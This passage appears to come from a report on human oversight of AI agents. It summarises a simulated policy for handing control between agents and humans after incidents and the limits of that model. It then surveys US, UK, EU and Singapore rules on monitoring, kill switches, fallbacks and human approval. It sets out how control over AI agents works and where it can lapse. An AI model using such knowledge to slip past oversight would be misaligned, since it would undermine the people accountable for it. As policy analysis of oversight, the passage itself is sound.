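In the simulated run shown in the paper, the policy became more likely to take control after incidents. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less and became more likely to hand control back to the AI. It used people more when the knock-on effects were stronger. When the AI started in control, people were in control 0.9% of the time with effects at half the standard strength, 46% at the standard strength and 74% at one and a half times that strength.

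The results were just as sensitive to cost. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard figure to 25% above it cut the human share from 76% to 14%, so a company that misjudged this cost could end up with a very different policy. A higher fee for each handover made the policy more likely to stay in its starting mode.

In their model, Yan and colleagues assume that a supervisor sees every incident immediately. They note that if detection were slow, incidents could accumulate before anyone took over. They also hold the severity of incidents fixed and assume in their simulator that checking works.

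The simulator's constant baseline of incidents is a bigger limitation when the whole environment changes. An outside shock would raise that baseline, and checking in the simulator reduces only the knock-on incidents. If the baseline in the simplified example rose from one incident a day to ten, the total would rise from two to 20, and even perfect checking would leave ten. The simulator also has only one project and a human who can always take over, whereas a shock could make 1,000 agents need human help on the same day.

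The rule for handing control back depends on the AI continuing to make suggestions in human mode, which makes a week without incidents some evidence that it has recovered. If a company turned its agents off completely, a quiet week would be no evidence of recovery.

### What current rules require

Banks have the most detailed rules on models, but those rules do not always cover agents. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good monitoring as checking whether a model still works when customers, data or markets change. If the model no longer works, the bank may need to add an overlay, adjust the model or rebuild it. The guidance also advises banks to consider whether shared data and assumptions could make several models fail together, as happened in 2020.

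However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. Banks should use their general risk management to choose controls for these systems. The guidance is not enforceable, though regulators can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

A later framework does cover agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) for its examiners in November. The title comes from the US government's new term for AI. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

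The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that, for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system and switch to a fallback. The firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements, but Tolomia reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) that examiners' standard questions now include kill switches.

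In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own principles since May 2024, set out in *SS1/23* (2023). They cover banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, and they apply to every model that informs business decisions, regardless of the technology. One of the five principles is about limiting the harm from a model's weaknesses.

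In a draft of these principles, the PRA (2022) proposed that banks set a maximum tolerance for how far a model's performance could deviate from expectations. If performance exceeded that limit, they would use measures such as alternative models, closer monitoring or recalibration. Exceptions to normal model use would be temporary and need senior management's support.

In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, published *Our approach to Agentic AI*. It sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services.

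Some regulators doubt that human review of individual decisions is the best safeguard. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to maintain overall accountability. A bank that could review only 1,500 of its 15,000 daily escalations would have to rely on something other than case-by-case approval anyway.

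The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for uses it classes as high-risk, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Developers must design these systems so that people can monitor them, override or reverse their output, and stop them in a safe state. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

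Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary but covers agents in any industry. It recommends limiting what agents can do, requiring human approval at important points such as before irreversible actions, introducing agents gradually and monitoring them afterwards. Of these documents, it best fits an agent that orders flour for a grocer's shop, because the shop is not a bank and the ordering is not a high-risk use under the EU's Act.
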